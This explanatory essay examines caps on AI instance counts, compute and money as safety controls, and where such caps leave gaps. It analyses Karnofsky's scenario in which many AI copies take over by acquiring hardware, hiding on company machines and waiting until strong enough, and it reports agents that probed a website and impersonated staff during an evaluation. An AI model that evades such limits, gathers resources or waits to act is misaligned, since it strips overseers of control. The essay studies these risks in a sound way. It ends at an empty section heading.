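# Capping instance counts, compute and money available to AI systems

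## What an instance is and what it means to cap a system's resources

Resource caps limit how many copies of an AI model can run at once, how much computation they can use, how much money they can spend, and whether they can obtain servers for themselves. Software companies already set such limits to control bills and server load. Some people have proposed using them for safety as well, partly out of concern that a very large number of copies working together could overpower the people who oversee them.

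Proposals to cap AI systems' resources are concerned with misaligned systems, which pursue something other than what their developers or users intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a badly specified objective can make a system dangerous even if it has no hostility. The point of no return is the moment after which people could no longer regain control, even if no harm is yet visible.

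### From weights to swarms

Training a language model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. An instance is one running copy of the model. Each instance has its own context, which is the text it works from: its instructions, the files it has read, and what it has written so far. Two instances of one model have the same weights and therefore much the same abilities, but neither has access to the other's context unless something passes text between them.

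An agent is one or more instances with tools and a goal, acting over many steps. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from models by their memory and goals. A bare model maps a prompt to a response and keeps nothing afterwards, while an agent runs in a loop, accumulates memory, and decides what to do as it goes. If a developer asks a coding agent to replace an online shop's payment system, the developer is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts.

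The agent reads the request and starts ten sub-agents, so the payment task now runs on eleven instances. One sub-agent traces how the old system stores card details, another lists every page that depends on it, and so on. Commercial tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already work this way. Each call to a sub-agent in Claude Code creates a new instance, which does its part of the work and returns a summary. The new instance usually starts without the parent agent's conversation, except for a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation so far.

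Those eleven instances may not be equally capable. A sub-agent in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as its parent, but the user can assign it a smaller, cheaper one, so a simple count can treat strong and weak instances as equal. The count can also grow, because sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. If each one started ten more, the three layers would contain 1,110 sub-agents.

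In the simplest arrangement, the ten instances report only to the agent that started them. If they exchange information while they work, by sending messages or leaving notes in a shared folder, they form a swarm, even if nobody designed them to. Whether the ten and the agent that started them count as one system or several is a separate question, which shared weights alone do not settle.

### Tokens, FLOP and shared accelerators

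Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processing each token takes arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two FLOP per weight to process one token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion FLOP. Many current models use only some of their weights for any given token, in which case only those count. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it.

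The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for it. One accelerator normally serves many instances at once, because a single instance would use only a small part of its computing capacity. To write one token, the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory. Suppose it can do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and read 4 trillion bytes per second, round figures not far from those of recent data-center chips. If the 100 billion weights take up one byte each, the chip can read them all 40 times a second, so a single instance gets at most 40 tokens a second. That uses 8 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1% of the chip's capacity.

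The remaining 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle unless other instances use it. Each time the chip reads a weight, it can apply it to the next token of fifty different instances before reading another. Each instance still gets 40 tokens a second, for a total of about 2,000, and the fifty together use roughly 40% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. On these figures, 125 instances would use all of it, though the memory that holds their contexts often runs out sooner. Very large models need several accelerators to hold one copy of the weights, but instances can share the group in the same way.

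So the payment task and its eleven instances could run on a small fraction of one machine, alongside requests from strangers, and a twelfth would add very little to the load. The number of chips is therefore a poor guide to the number of instances. The number of instances is also a poor guide to computation, because an instance that is waiting for a test to finish uses almost none. Foster similarly observes that agents can be "running" in the sense that they hold their state and wait for an occasion to act.

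### Four resources and how they convert

A cap might cover instances, inference compute, money, and infrastructure that an agent has provisioned for itself, meaning compute, accounts or credentials that it obtained without a person approving each acquisition. A system can often exchange one of these resources for another, at rates that vary.

Running more instances generally takes more inference compute. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that, compared with ordinary chats, single agents typically used about four times as many tokens and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Spare compute can also be used to run more instances.

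Token prices determine how much inference compute a dollar cap allows. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes an evaluation tool called Inspect. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a page of the tool's manual, gives sample prices of $10.00 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. At those prices, a $2.00 budget spent entirely on output would buy 200,000 tokens from Sonnet or 4 million from Luna, twenty times as many. If prices fell, the same budget would buy more tokens.

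An agent with money can get instances in two ways. It can pay a model provider for tokens, in which case the provider runs the instances and can cut them off. Or it can rent accelerators and load a model whose weights it has, such as one a developer has published for anyone to download. If, for illustration, an accelerator rents for $3 an hour and serves fifty instances, each instance costs six cents an hour, and $1,000 would run 1,000 instances for nearly 17 hours.

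Instances can also bring in money if somebody pays for their work, and rented capacity might be resold. Each of these conversions depends on a condition, such as having an account, a set of weights or a paying customer. A safeguard can restrict that condition as well as the quantity of a resource. But a cap on one resource does little if the others are uncapped. A limit of ten sub-agents inside the coding tool would not restrain the payment agent if it could rent a server and start more instances there.

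Foster sketches an accident of this type without ill intent. An agent monitoring a cloud deployment detects an anomaly and responds by provisioning machines and calling paid services, and the cost becomes visible only after the budget is gone.

### Stock, rate and total caps

A cap can apply to a stock, a rate or a total.

A stock cap limits how much exists at one moment. In Claude Code, Anthropic sets a default of 20 sub-agents running at once in a session, and an attempt to start another fails until the count drops. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a comparable setting that does not count the main thread, so the payment task would count as ten agents, not eleven. Such details matter when comparing limits across companies. In Claude Code, resuming a finished sub-agent takes up a slot without a check against the limit, so the running count can exceed 20. One of the tool's modes is exempt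 from the limit.

A rate cap limits how much the system uses per unit of time, measured for example in FLOP/s, tokens per minute or dollars per day. Model providers set rate limits for their customers, and a customer who exceeds one gets an error and has to wait.

A total cap limits what a task or run may use from start to finish. Examples in UK AISI's manual limit a single test problem to 500,000 tokens, $2.00 or 15 minutes, after which the attempt ends and the software scores whatever the AI system has produced. *Budget*, from the manual of the software company Docker, describes a cap on money, tokens or working time that applies to the combined use of all agents in a run.

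Each form of cap leaves a gap. Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of sub-agents in a session, so with 20 running at once for three minutes each, a session could use 400 in an hour. A total of 500,000 tokens doesn't limit how fast a system uses them. One instance could use them in an afternoon, or fifty could use them in a few minutes, which matters if the aim is to leave people time to react. A limit of $10 a day still allows $3,650 a year. A total that applies per task constrains very little if the number of tasks is unlimited.

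Caps also cover only what the software can measure. Inspect's limit on working time excludes the time an attempt spends waiting for a model connection or a person's approval. During these waits, the limit also doesn't count background processes or commands that a sandboxed agent runs on its own, so UK AISI advises users to set a limit on clock time as well. Inspect's token and cost limits take effect when the agent calls the model, so an agent doing something else, such as running a long computation on a rented machine, would not trigger them.

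### Limits from outside and instructions to the model

Strictly speaking, a cap is a limit that something outside the model enforces. Telling a model to be economical is not a cap, although the two can look similar.

Anthropic's research system is an example of a limit set by instruction. Early versions made mistakes such as starting 50 sub-agents for a simple query, so the engineers wrote scaling rules into the prompt: one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four sub-agents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. They found that this helped, but it depended on the model following the rules, which could not themselves have stopped it from starting 50 sub-agents again. The limit of 20 in Claude Code is enforced by the software, which does not start another sub-agent whatever the model outputs. The error message also tells the model not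 to retry, and that part is an instruction.

Instructing a model to stay within a limit is often enough for ordinary cost control, but it is a weak safeguard against misalignment, where the concern is that the model won't do what people ask.

Foster takes an engineering approach and asks for more than external limits. A conventional operating system allots a program a set amount of memory and may kill it if it takes more. For agents, he argues, that can come too late, after the money is spent or an irreversible action taken. He wants agents to reason about their budgets, so that they can simplify their approach as funds run low, and he also wants enforcement that predicts usage and intervenes before the budget runs out. Predictive enforcement applies to safety much better than self-budgeting does. An agent that manages its own budget well is useful, but it cannot be relied on to do so if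 its aims are wrong. A check that runs before each purchase or new instance does not depend on the agent's aims, as long as the agent cannot alter the check.

### What present limits are for

Most limits in use today exist to control cost and load. An earlier edition of the Codex manual, OpenAI's *Subagents*, advised users to keep nesting shallow because deeper nesting raises token use, delay and the load on the user's machine. UK AISI recommends limits on test problems because models get stuck on tasks they have no realistic chance of finishing. Docker's tool sets no budget by default.

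Inspect's concurrency setting, for example, allows at most 100 simultaneous connections to each model by default. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, the setting exists because model providers limit how fast a customer can send requests, although it sounds like a cap on instances. The software starts with 20 simultaneous requests and raises the number for as long as the provider keeps up. When the provider reports that a rate limit has been reached, the software cuts the number by a fifth, then starts raising it again. *Model Concurrency* advises users whose runs stay at the maximum without ever being cut back to raise the maximum until occasional cuts appear.

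The setting limits instances only loosely because it counts requests, and an instance waiting for a test to finish has no request in flight. More importantly, its purpose is to find the highest load the provider will accept. To use it as a safety cap, someone would have to choose the number on other grounds and keep it fixed even when there was spare capacity.

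## The argument that many copies could overpower people

An argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, gives one reason to hold an AI system below the capacity available for it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argued that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity by outnumbering it. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had concentrated on systems far more intelligent than any human, which might invent new weapons or manipulate people with great skill. Karnofsky also took that danger seriously, but he thought there was reason to worry even if AI systems never became that intelligent.

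His argument has four premises:

1. Developers build a model that can do any work a person could do remotely from a computer, and they can copy it.
2. The hardware that trained the model can run a very large number of copies.
3. The copies work together toward an aim that conflicts with people's.
4. That much labor is enough to defeat humanity, even if no copy is more capable than a skilled human.

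Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes the systems share an aim and asks only who would win. Whether copies of one model would share an aim is a separate question.

### Copying a worker

Copying a model takes little more than copying a file. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the essay with him, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that anyone with the software can copy it freely, but hardware costs money. A developer with twice as many computers can run two instances of an AI worker and give them different jobs. A human workforce can't grow this way, because each new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate.

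Shulman also estimated how much labor this could provide. Factories make tens of millions of advanced accelerators a year. He imagined AI software that learns as efficiently as people do, has no major weaknesses and works all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week. Assuming it would also have wider knowledge and closer focus, he estimated that each accelerator could do the work of 40 or more of today's AI researchers and chip engineers, which gives a workforce of hundreds of millions. This figure counts equivalent workers, not instances. Longer hours account for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of ten comes from assuming that each AI worker is much better than an average professional.

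Current models fall short of that description, though not on every task. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of capabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a much better result on a narrower job. Anthropic gave nine parallel Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research, and they closed 97% of the performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

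A large number of today's instances would make a workforce that is excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others. Adding copies wouldn't fix this, because every copy has the same gaps.

### Karnofsky's arithmetic

For his numbers, Karnofsky used a report by Ajeya Cotra known as "biological anchors", which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run a model able to transform the economy. He assumed that such a model arrives around 2036, that training it takes about 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the running time that the same amount of computation would buy:

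10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this is roughly 317 million years. Karnofsky rounds it to 300 million and so gets several hundred million copies running for about a year each. He compares this with the US armed forces, which are less than a hundredth of that size even with their reserves, and with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies would equal 5–10% of that population.

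The division gives the total working time. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. A cluster that did the training in a year could run about 317 million copies. One that did it in three months must be four times as fast, so it could run four times as many.

The result depends heavily on how much compute one copy needs to run. Karnofsky assumes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Substituting her estimate and changing nothing else leaves about 32 million copies. But he points out that using all of her central assumptions would give a higher number than his, because he chose assumptions under which AI arrives fairly soon, and those require less training compute. The more compute a model takes to train relative to what one copy takes to run, the more copies its training hardware can support.

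A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would be enormous by present standards. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If it started at 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, it would take a little over four years to reach 10³⁰ at that rate.

The number of copies a developer can run also depends on who owns the hardware. A developer that rented its computers might have spent its whole budget on training and have nothing left for running copies. The usual reply is that investors who funded a speculative project would probably put up as much again once it had worked. A developer could also rent far more hardware than it trained on, in which case the size of the training run would not limit the number of copies.

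### The cost of reasoning models

Karnofsky wrote his essay before reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write out long working before they answer. OpenAI's o3, an early one, cost roughly $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. Some readers objected that if the first human-level models are that expensive, nobody could afford to run hundreds of millions of them.

Prices have since fallen fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled current and past prices for running benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman later estimated a fall of about 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks, as summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At those rates, a $3,000 task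 would cost between about $18 and $120 two years later.

These prices are for matching an old result, though, and the newest model may still be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from using costlier models. The first model to reach human level could therefore be too expensive to run in large numbers, then become cheap a year or two later. If so, the expense would delay Karnofsky's scenario but not rule it out. The delay would be useful because people could study the model while few copies existed.

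The nine Claude agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour, which gives a rough idea of recent costs. At that rate, a million agents working around the clock would cost about $197 billion a year. Karnofsky's 300 million would cost about $59 trillion, roughly half of the world's economic output. If prices fell tenfold a year, the larger bill would fall to about $590 billion after two years. The $18,000 may also include computation for the agents' experiments, in which case the agents themselves cost less.

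With the same compute, a developer can to some extent choose between running a few instances that each reason for a long time and many that each reason briefly. Fewer, slower and more careful instances might be just as dangerous as a larger group. The objection is strong against the literal claim that there would be several hundred million workers, but weaker against the worry about the total amount of labor.

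### How many instances could run today

Estimates of how many AI workers exist, or soon could, range from tens of thousands to billions, mainly because they count different things.

The lowest figure is the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic actually had running at once on its main internal platform in September 2026. It excludes the instances serving Anthropic's customers and counts only what the company chose to run there, which may be far less than its hardware could support.

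Other estimates start from hardware. *Counting AGIs*, an essay that collects several of them, quotes an estimate of about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running in parallel, each producing ten words a second. This figure counts streams of text and doesn't imply that GPT-4 could do a person's job.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to convert tokens into human working days. They combined two methods to estimate that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. One method divides the company's inference compute by the computation needed per token, and the other multiplies the number of ChatGPT messages by their likely length.

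They then estimated how many tokens make up a day of human work, using two methods. The first starts from the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives about 80 million workers. The second starts from GPT-5's use of between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so a day's work would need between 800,000 and 8 million. That gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Denain and colleagues settled on 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They stress that this applies only to tasks AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

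The upper end of their interval happens to match Karnofsky's number, but a simple calculation suggests that his method of deriving it doesn't suit current models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of training text, while running the model takes two. The compute used to train a model could therefore run it on about three times as many tokens as its training text contained. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that is 60 trillion. At 240,000 tokens a day and 250 working days a year, this equals about a million years of human work, or about 1/300 of Karnofsky's total. The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which also uses a great deal of compute and would raise the figure.

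Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects something in between. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the resources used to train a powerful future model could run "millions of instances" of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he says matches the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027. Each instance would also be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses, but as a thought experiment about national security, not an estimate of how many instances will run.

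AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, similarly predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. In thinking time alone, that equals 50 million people.

The largest figures are for all the world's AI hardware. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if they ran on efficient open models. No single company would own all these chips. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. If they kept that share, they could together run 7 million to 51 million of the frontier-model agents.

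Measurements on real hardware make such totals believable. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve while still responding fast enough. On this test NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per accelerator for its GB300 system running a DeepSeek model, compared with 1.4 for its older H200. NVIDIA also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300, so a data center that devoted a full gigawatt to them could serve about 61 million. But the two GB300 figures together imply less than one kilowatt per accelerator, and a real site also has to power cooling and other equipment, so it would serve fewer.

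The capacity to run AI agents is also growing faster than compute measured in FLOP/s. Epoch AI reports that agent capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year while compute rose 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips, so a forecast based on FLOP/s alone would have missed much of the growth.

Karnofsky's premise about numbers has therefore held up fairly well. Even if his figure of several hundred million is too high for one company, millions of instances could realistically be running at once within a few years. The argument is weaker where it assumes that each instance can do any skilled person's job and that all of them pursue one aim. Today's instances mostly work on unrelated tasks for different customers.

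### From a large workforce to defeat

Three hundred million is less than the population of the United States, and no country has been able to rule the rest of the world just by being that large. Karnofsky answers that several hundred million copies would be only the start. They could earn money to buy or rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had, which might take their number into the billions. Many of them might have the skills of scientists, engineers or financial traders. The argument thus depends at least as much on growth as on the starting number, and limits on money and on access to new hardware would directly affect that growth.

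Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find ways to keep running even if people tried to switch off their servers. For instance, they could use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to rent property for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. Once they had a safe base, they could expand it and develop weapons. He calls this account speculative and doesn't rest his case on any particular step. Amodei similarly thinks his imagined country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He argues that AI systems could make up for their lack of bodies by taking control of existing robots or speeding up the development of new ones.

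Both men assume that a large amount of skilled mental labor converts fairly easily into physical power, but there are reasons to doubt this. A new product needs prototypes, trials and often regulatory approval, and having a thousand times as many workers think about it would not make these steps a thousand times faster. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would struggle to give them useful work, and any large team also faces diminishing returns. Rival governments would react too, and might try to seize or sabotage the hardware. In support of the assumption, companies would probably have years of practice with weaker systems by then, and stronger AI systems could manage the others.

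Sienicki and Sienicki usefully argue that an account of catastrophe has to explain how the harmful process starts, how it spreads, why attempts to stop it fail and why people can't recover afterward, and that evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest. Evidence about the number of instances mostly concerns how far and how fast harm could spread, and gives no reason to expect the process to start. But Sienicki and Sienicki also hold that fairly limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy enough of them, which supports Karnofsky's point that scale can matter without superhuman intelligence.

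Another common reply is that no single AI system could dominate because many companies and governments will have AI. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the AI systems cooperate with one another against people, because the danger then depends on their combined number and resources. If he is right, a cap on each company would not be enough, since the total could keep growing as more companies acquired AI.

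At least one critic of the essay accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but thinks the huge number of copies adds little to the case for it. The developer of the first human-level model might have it to itself for only six months to two years, which leaves little time to find work for hundreds of millions of instances. Governments racing for an advantage could also build hardened, secret research sites and let AI run much of them. A misaligned system would then have a protected base without needing an enormous number of copies to win one.

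This criticism is a problem for caps. A limit of one million copies leaves a wide margin if a takeover needs hundreds of millions, and it still allows a great deal of useful work. But if a few thousand well-placed copies are enough, that limit offers almost no protection, and the main concern becomes the harm a small group could do.

Karnofsky also considers a case in which people are cautious and use only a tiny part of the world's computers for human-level AI. A single system that broke into enough of the remaining computers could make copies of itself, earn money and rent more. He considers this situation in many ways more dangerous than one with AI everywhere, because the system would have little competition for the hardware. A low cap on approved instances would not by itself prevent a system from doing this.

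### Setting limits before anything goes wrong

A cap imposed only after a system misbehaves could come too late, although waiting would avoid limiting systems that turn out to be harmless. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems mostly behave well while their numbers grow, as a discontented population might put off a revolt until it has a real chance of winning. People keep adding copies in the meantime because the copies are profitable.

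Suppose that a system would turn on its developer only if it was likely to succeed, and that this would take a million instances. With 10,000 instances, it would do its assigned work and look like a system with harmless aims. A developer who planned to impose a limit at the first sign of trouble would raise the number step by step to a million. The first sign would come only when the system acted, and by then it might be able to resist a limit. A limit of 100,000, set in advance and enforced from outside, would work even if nobody could tell whether the system was harmless or waiting to act.

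Gathering resources is a poor warning sign, because money and computing power are useful for almost any task. An agent that asks for another server while replacing a shop's payment system may simply need one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that resources, continued operation and freedom of action can all become valuable to a system as means, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

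Amodei gives a reason for early limits that applies even if a system isn't deliberately waiting to act. Models behave differently in different circumstances, so a fault that arises in training might not appear in testing or in small-scale use. He suggests, for instance, that a model might pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. Such a model could work normally for months and go wrong only in a situation its developers had never tested. A cap on instances would limit how many went wrong at once.

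He rejects the stronger claim that training inevitably produces systems that seek power. He thinks it treats a loose argument about incentives as proof and assumes that models pursue one narrow goal, while researchers at Anthropic have found a wide range of humanlike motivations in them. If he is right, a system that waits patiently for enough resources is one possibility among many. A cap would guard against such a system, but how much useful work is worth giving up for that protection depends on how likely the system is, which nobody can yet estimate well.

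Some current systems misbehave with very few resources. Epoch AI describes three events in October 2026 in which agents taking part in another organization's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. Such incidents let people respond early, and they are evidence against the idea that misaligned systems will always hide until they are strong. They can't rule out that some systems are hiding, because those systems would not have caused an incident.

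Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this sort and doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. His comparison with revolts may be too pessimistic. Civil wars divide people, but a clear warning of an AI takeover might unite them because almost everyone would lose from it. But countries have often failed to cooperate on problems that threatened all of them.

Setting a limit in advance is hard because nobody knows how many instances would be too many. If a system might act differently with more resources, its good behavior with 100,000 instances is weak evidence of what it would do with a million, so a developer who wants to raise the limit needs some other reason to trust the system.

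## How much more many instances achieve than one

A cap on instances limits harm only if the extra instances would have achieved something. When instances work on unrelated jobs, such as answering different customers, a thousand of them do a thousand times the work of one. Instances working on the same job have to divide it up, wait for one another's results and avoid duplicating work, so a thousand usually achieve far less than a thousand times as much. Karnofsky's premise that numbers are enough is about instances with a common aim, so it has to allow for these losses.

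Many instances might finish a job sooner than one would, or finish a job that one never would, however long it ran. If extra instances only save time, a cap delays the result and gives people longer to notice and respond. If the job can't be done without them, a cap could prevent it altogether.

### Effective speed

Economists describe the losses from working side by side with an exponent, λ (lambda). If N instances work on one job, their speed compared with a single instance is

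effective speed = N^λ

The parameter λ describes how much additional instances speed up work. At λ = 1, ten instances are ten times as fast as one, while at λ = 0 they are no faster. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, says economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter and that it usually lies between 0 and 1. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he estimated in 2026 that λ was 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. He says this is very close to economists' estimates for human teams.

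| Instances | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Speed at λ = 0.7 | Speed at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 |

On Ord's range, 10,000 instances work about 100 to 630 times as fast as one. Lowering a cap from 10,000 instances to 100 removes 99% of them, but a job that 10,000 finish in a day would take the remaining 100 only 10 to 25 days.

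Using N instances finishes the job sooner but takes more total work, because all N have to run until it is done. The total work grows by a factor of N^(1−λ). For 10,000 instances, this is about 16 times the work of a single instance at λ = 0.7 and 100 times at λ = 0.5. Anyone paying for the tokens therefore has a reason to use far fewer than 10,000 instances unless time is very valuable, but an agent running on computers it doesn't pay for lacks that reason.

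Ord's range for λ is about the same for AI instances as for human teams, so λ gives neither side an advantage when equally large groups of instances and people compete. It matters more when assessing a cap, which requires comparing a large group of instances with a small one.

Ord's single exponent is a simplification because it ignores differences between jobs. Part of the loss comes from steps that have to happen in order. Suppose 1% of a job can't be divided because every instance has to wait for the same experiment. By Amdahl's law, N instances then speed up the job by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99/N). This factor is about 50 for 100 instances and 99 for 10,000, so the cap would only halve the speed of this job. Applying Ord's exponent to 10,000 instances is also an extrapolation, because few experiments go beyond 100.

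Hardware limits also reduce the gain from running more agents. In *s³* (2026), a study of how to train swarms, agents on a shared server compete for slots and memory, so only some of them can write at any moment. Once the server is full, adding agents hardly increases the amount of work done.

### Finishing sooner

Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 agents for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model. According to Understanding AI, the largest gain came from increasing the team from one agent to ten, with much smaller gains beyond that. But with two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30. The smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so in this test the last 70 agents sped up the work without improving the final result.

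*RoboTeam* (2026) found much the same in a different setting, where agents control groups of robot arms using camera images. It compared a single agent with three multi-agent systems, all running GPT-6.1 Sol. Within 6 hours, the multi-agent systems completed 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent completed 14. With up to 24 hours per task, all four systems completed between 27 and 29. On tasks that both completed, the multi-agent systems were typically 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent. The gap was widest for the largest teams, where the median task took the single agent 22 hours and the best-organized multi-agent system, a hierarchy, 5.5 hours. Only 20 tasks were completed by all four systems, so they failed on partly different tasks, although chance could explain some of that.

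*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of λ. It describes a model trained to work as an organization, in which one agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same weights and share a message board. With eight hires, the score on a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. The average gain over 16 benchmarks was only 3.6 points, and the coding benchmarks showed no benefit.

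Zarov and colleagues then let the single agent think until it had used as many tokens as the organization. With this extra thinking, the single agent achieved about four fifths of the organization's gain. The organization reached similar scores about three times faster, based on calculated running times. If all nine agents took part, this implies a λ of about 0.5, since the square root of nine is three. The remaining fifth might come from something that extra thinking can't replace, or only from how they extended the thinking.

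Teams don't always save time. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that a lead agent with four or five workers wrote better programs than a solo agent but took longer. Even when the lead could keep working alongside the others, the teams took 1.4 or 3.1 times as long, depending on the setup. They also made at least 44 tool calls, compared with 19 to 22 for the solo agent. The teams did more work on each program, which λ can't describe because it applies only when groups of every size do the same job.

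The value of λ probably depends on training as well as on the job. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, has said that earlier reasoning models learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools to send messages. Zarov and colleagues provide some evidence that such training helps. Their setup lowered scores on 12 of 16 benchmarks for Nemotron 3 Super, a model built on the same base as theirs but without the training in organizations. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble working together as long-lived peers. If training fixes this, λ could rise, and a cap on instances would then cut speed by more than it does today.

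### Comparisons at equal compute

A team of agents that scores higher than a single agent has often also used more computation. *AutoSwarm* (2026), for example, reports that its way of organizing agents raised pass rates on long command-line tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. A gain like this could come from the teamwork or from using more tokens.

Researchers at Stanford University compared single agents with teams given the same compute. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that they tested four models on two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning, using five kinds of team, including chains of agents, debates and ensembles. The single agent almost always did best or tied for best. The researchers attribute this to handoffs between agents, which can lose information, while a single agent keeps everything in one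 line of reasoning.

That explanation assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, but models can overlook information in the middle of a long text. When the Stanford researchers heavily corrupted the input, structured teams did better than the single agent because dividing up the text helped them filter out the noise. Teams also helped more when the underlying model was weak. All of these tests involved reasoning about text, without tools.

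Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, reached a similar conclusion with agents that act in simulated environments. Their team had a planner, an executor and a critic, all running the same small model of 7 billion weights. They used an automatic search to improve the agents' instructions, with the same number of model calls available for the team as for a single agent. On 134 household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The search left the planner's and critic's instructions empty, and neither agent changed what the executor did. This is good evidence that assigning roles alone adds little to a weak model, but almost no evidence about what hundreds of copies of a strong model could achieve.

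Kim and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, covering 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five ways of arranging agents. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, summarize the result as a rule that a team helps if a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks, and hurts if the single agent does better. This makes sense in principle, because a strong agent leaves less to improve and coordination still adds overhead. However, the statistics are weak. The effect that produces the threshold disappears after correcting for dependence between results within a group. The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 further comparisons, but each used only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues present it as a practical guide, not a general law.

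Yang and Shi tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations and found no benefit from teams in their main comparison. Under a token limit, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. But the agent that planned the team's work couldn't see the descriptions of the tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. The result may therefore reflect a badly built team more than teams in general.

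A team that only ties with a single instance at equal compute can still be much faster. One instance can write only so many tokens a second, so it needs much longer than a team to use the same number. These comparisons suggest that a company won't save money by using teams, but they are less reassuring about an AI system that has plenty of compute and little time.

### Jobs that one instance might never finish

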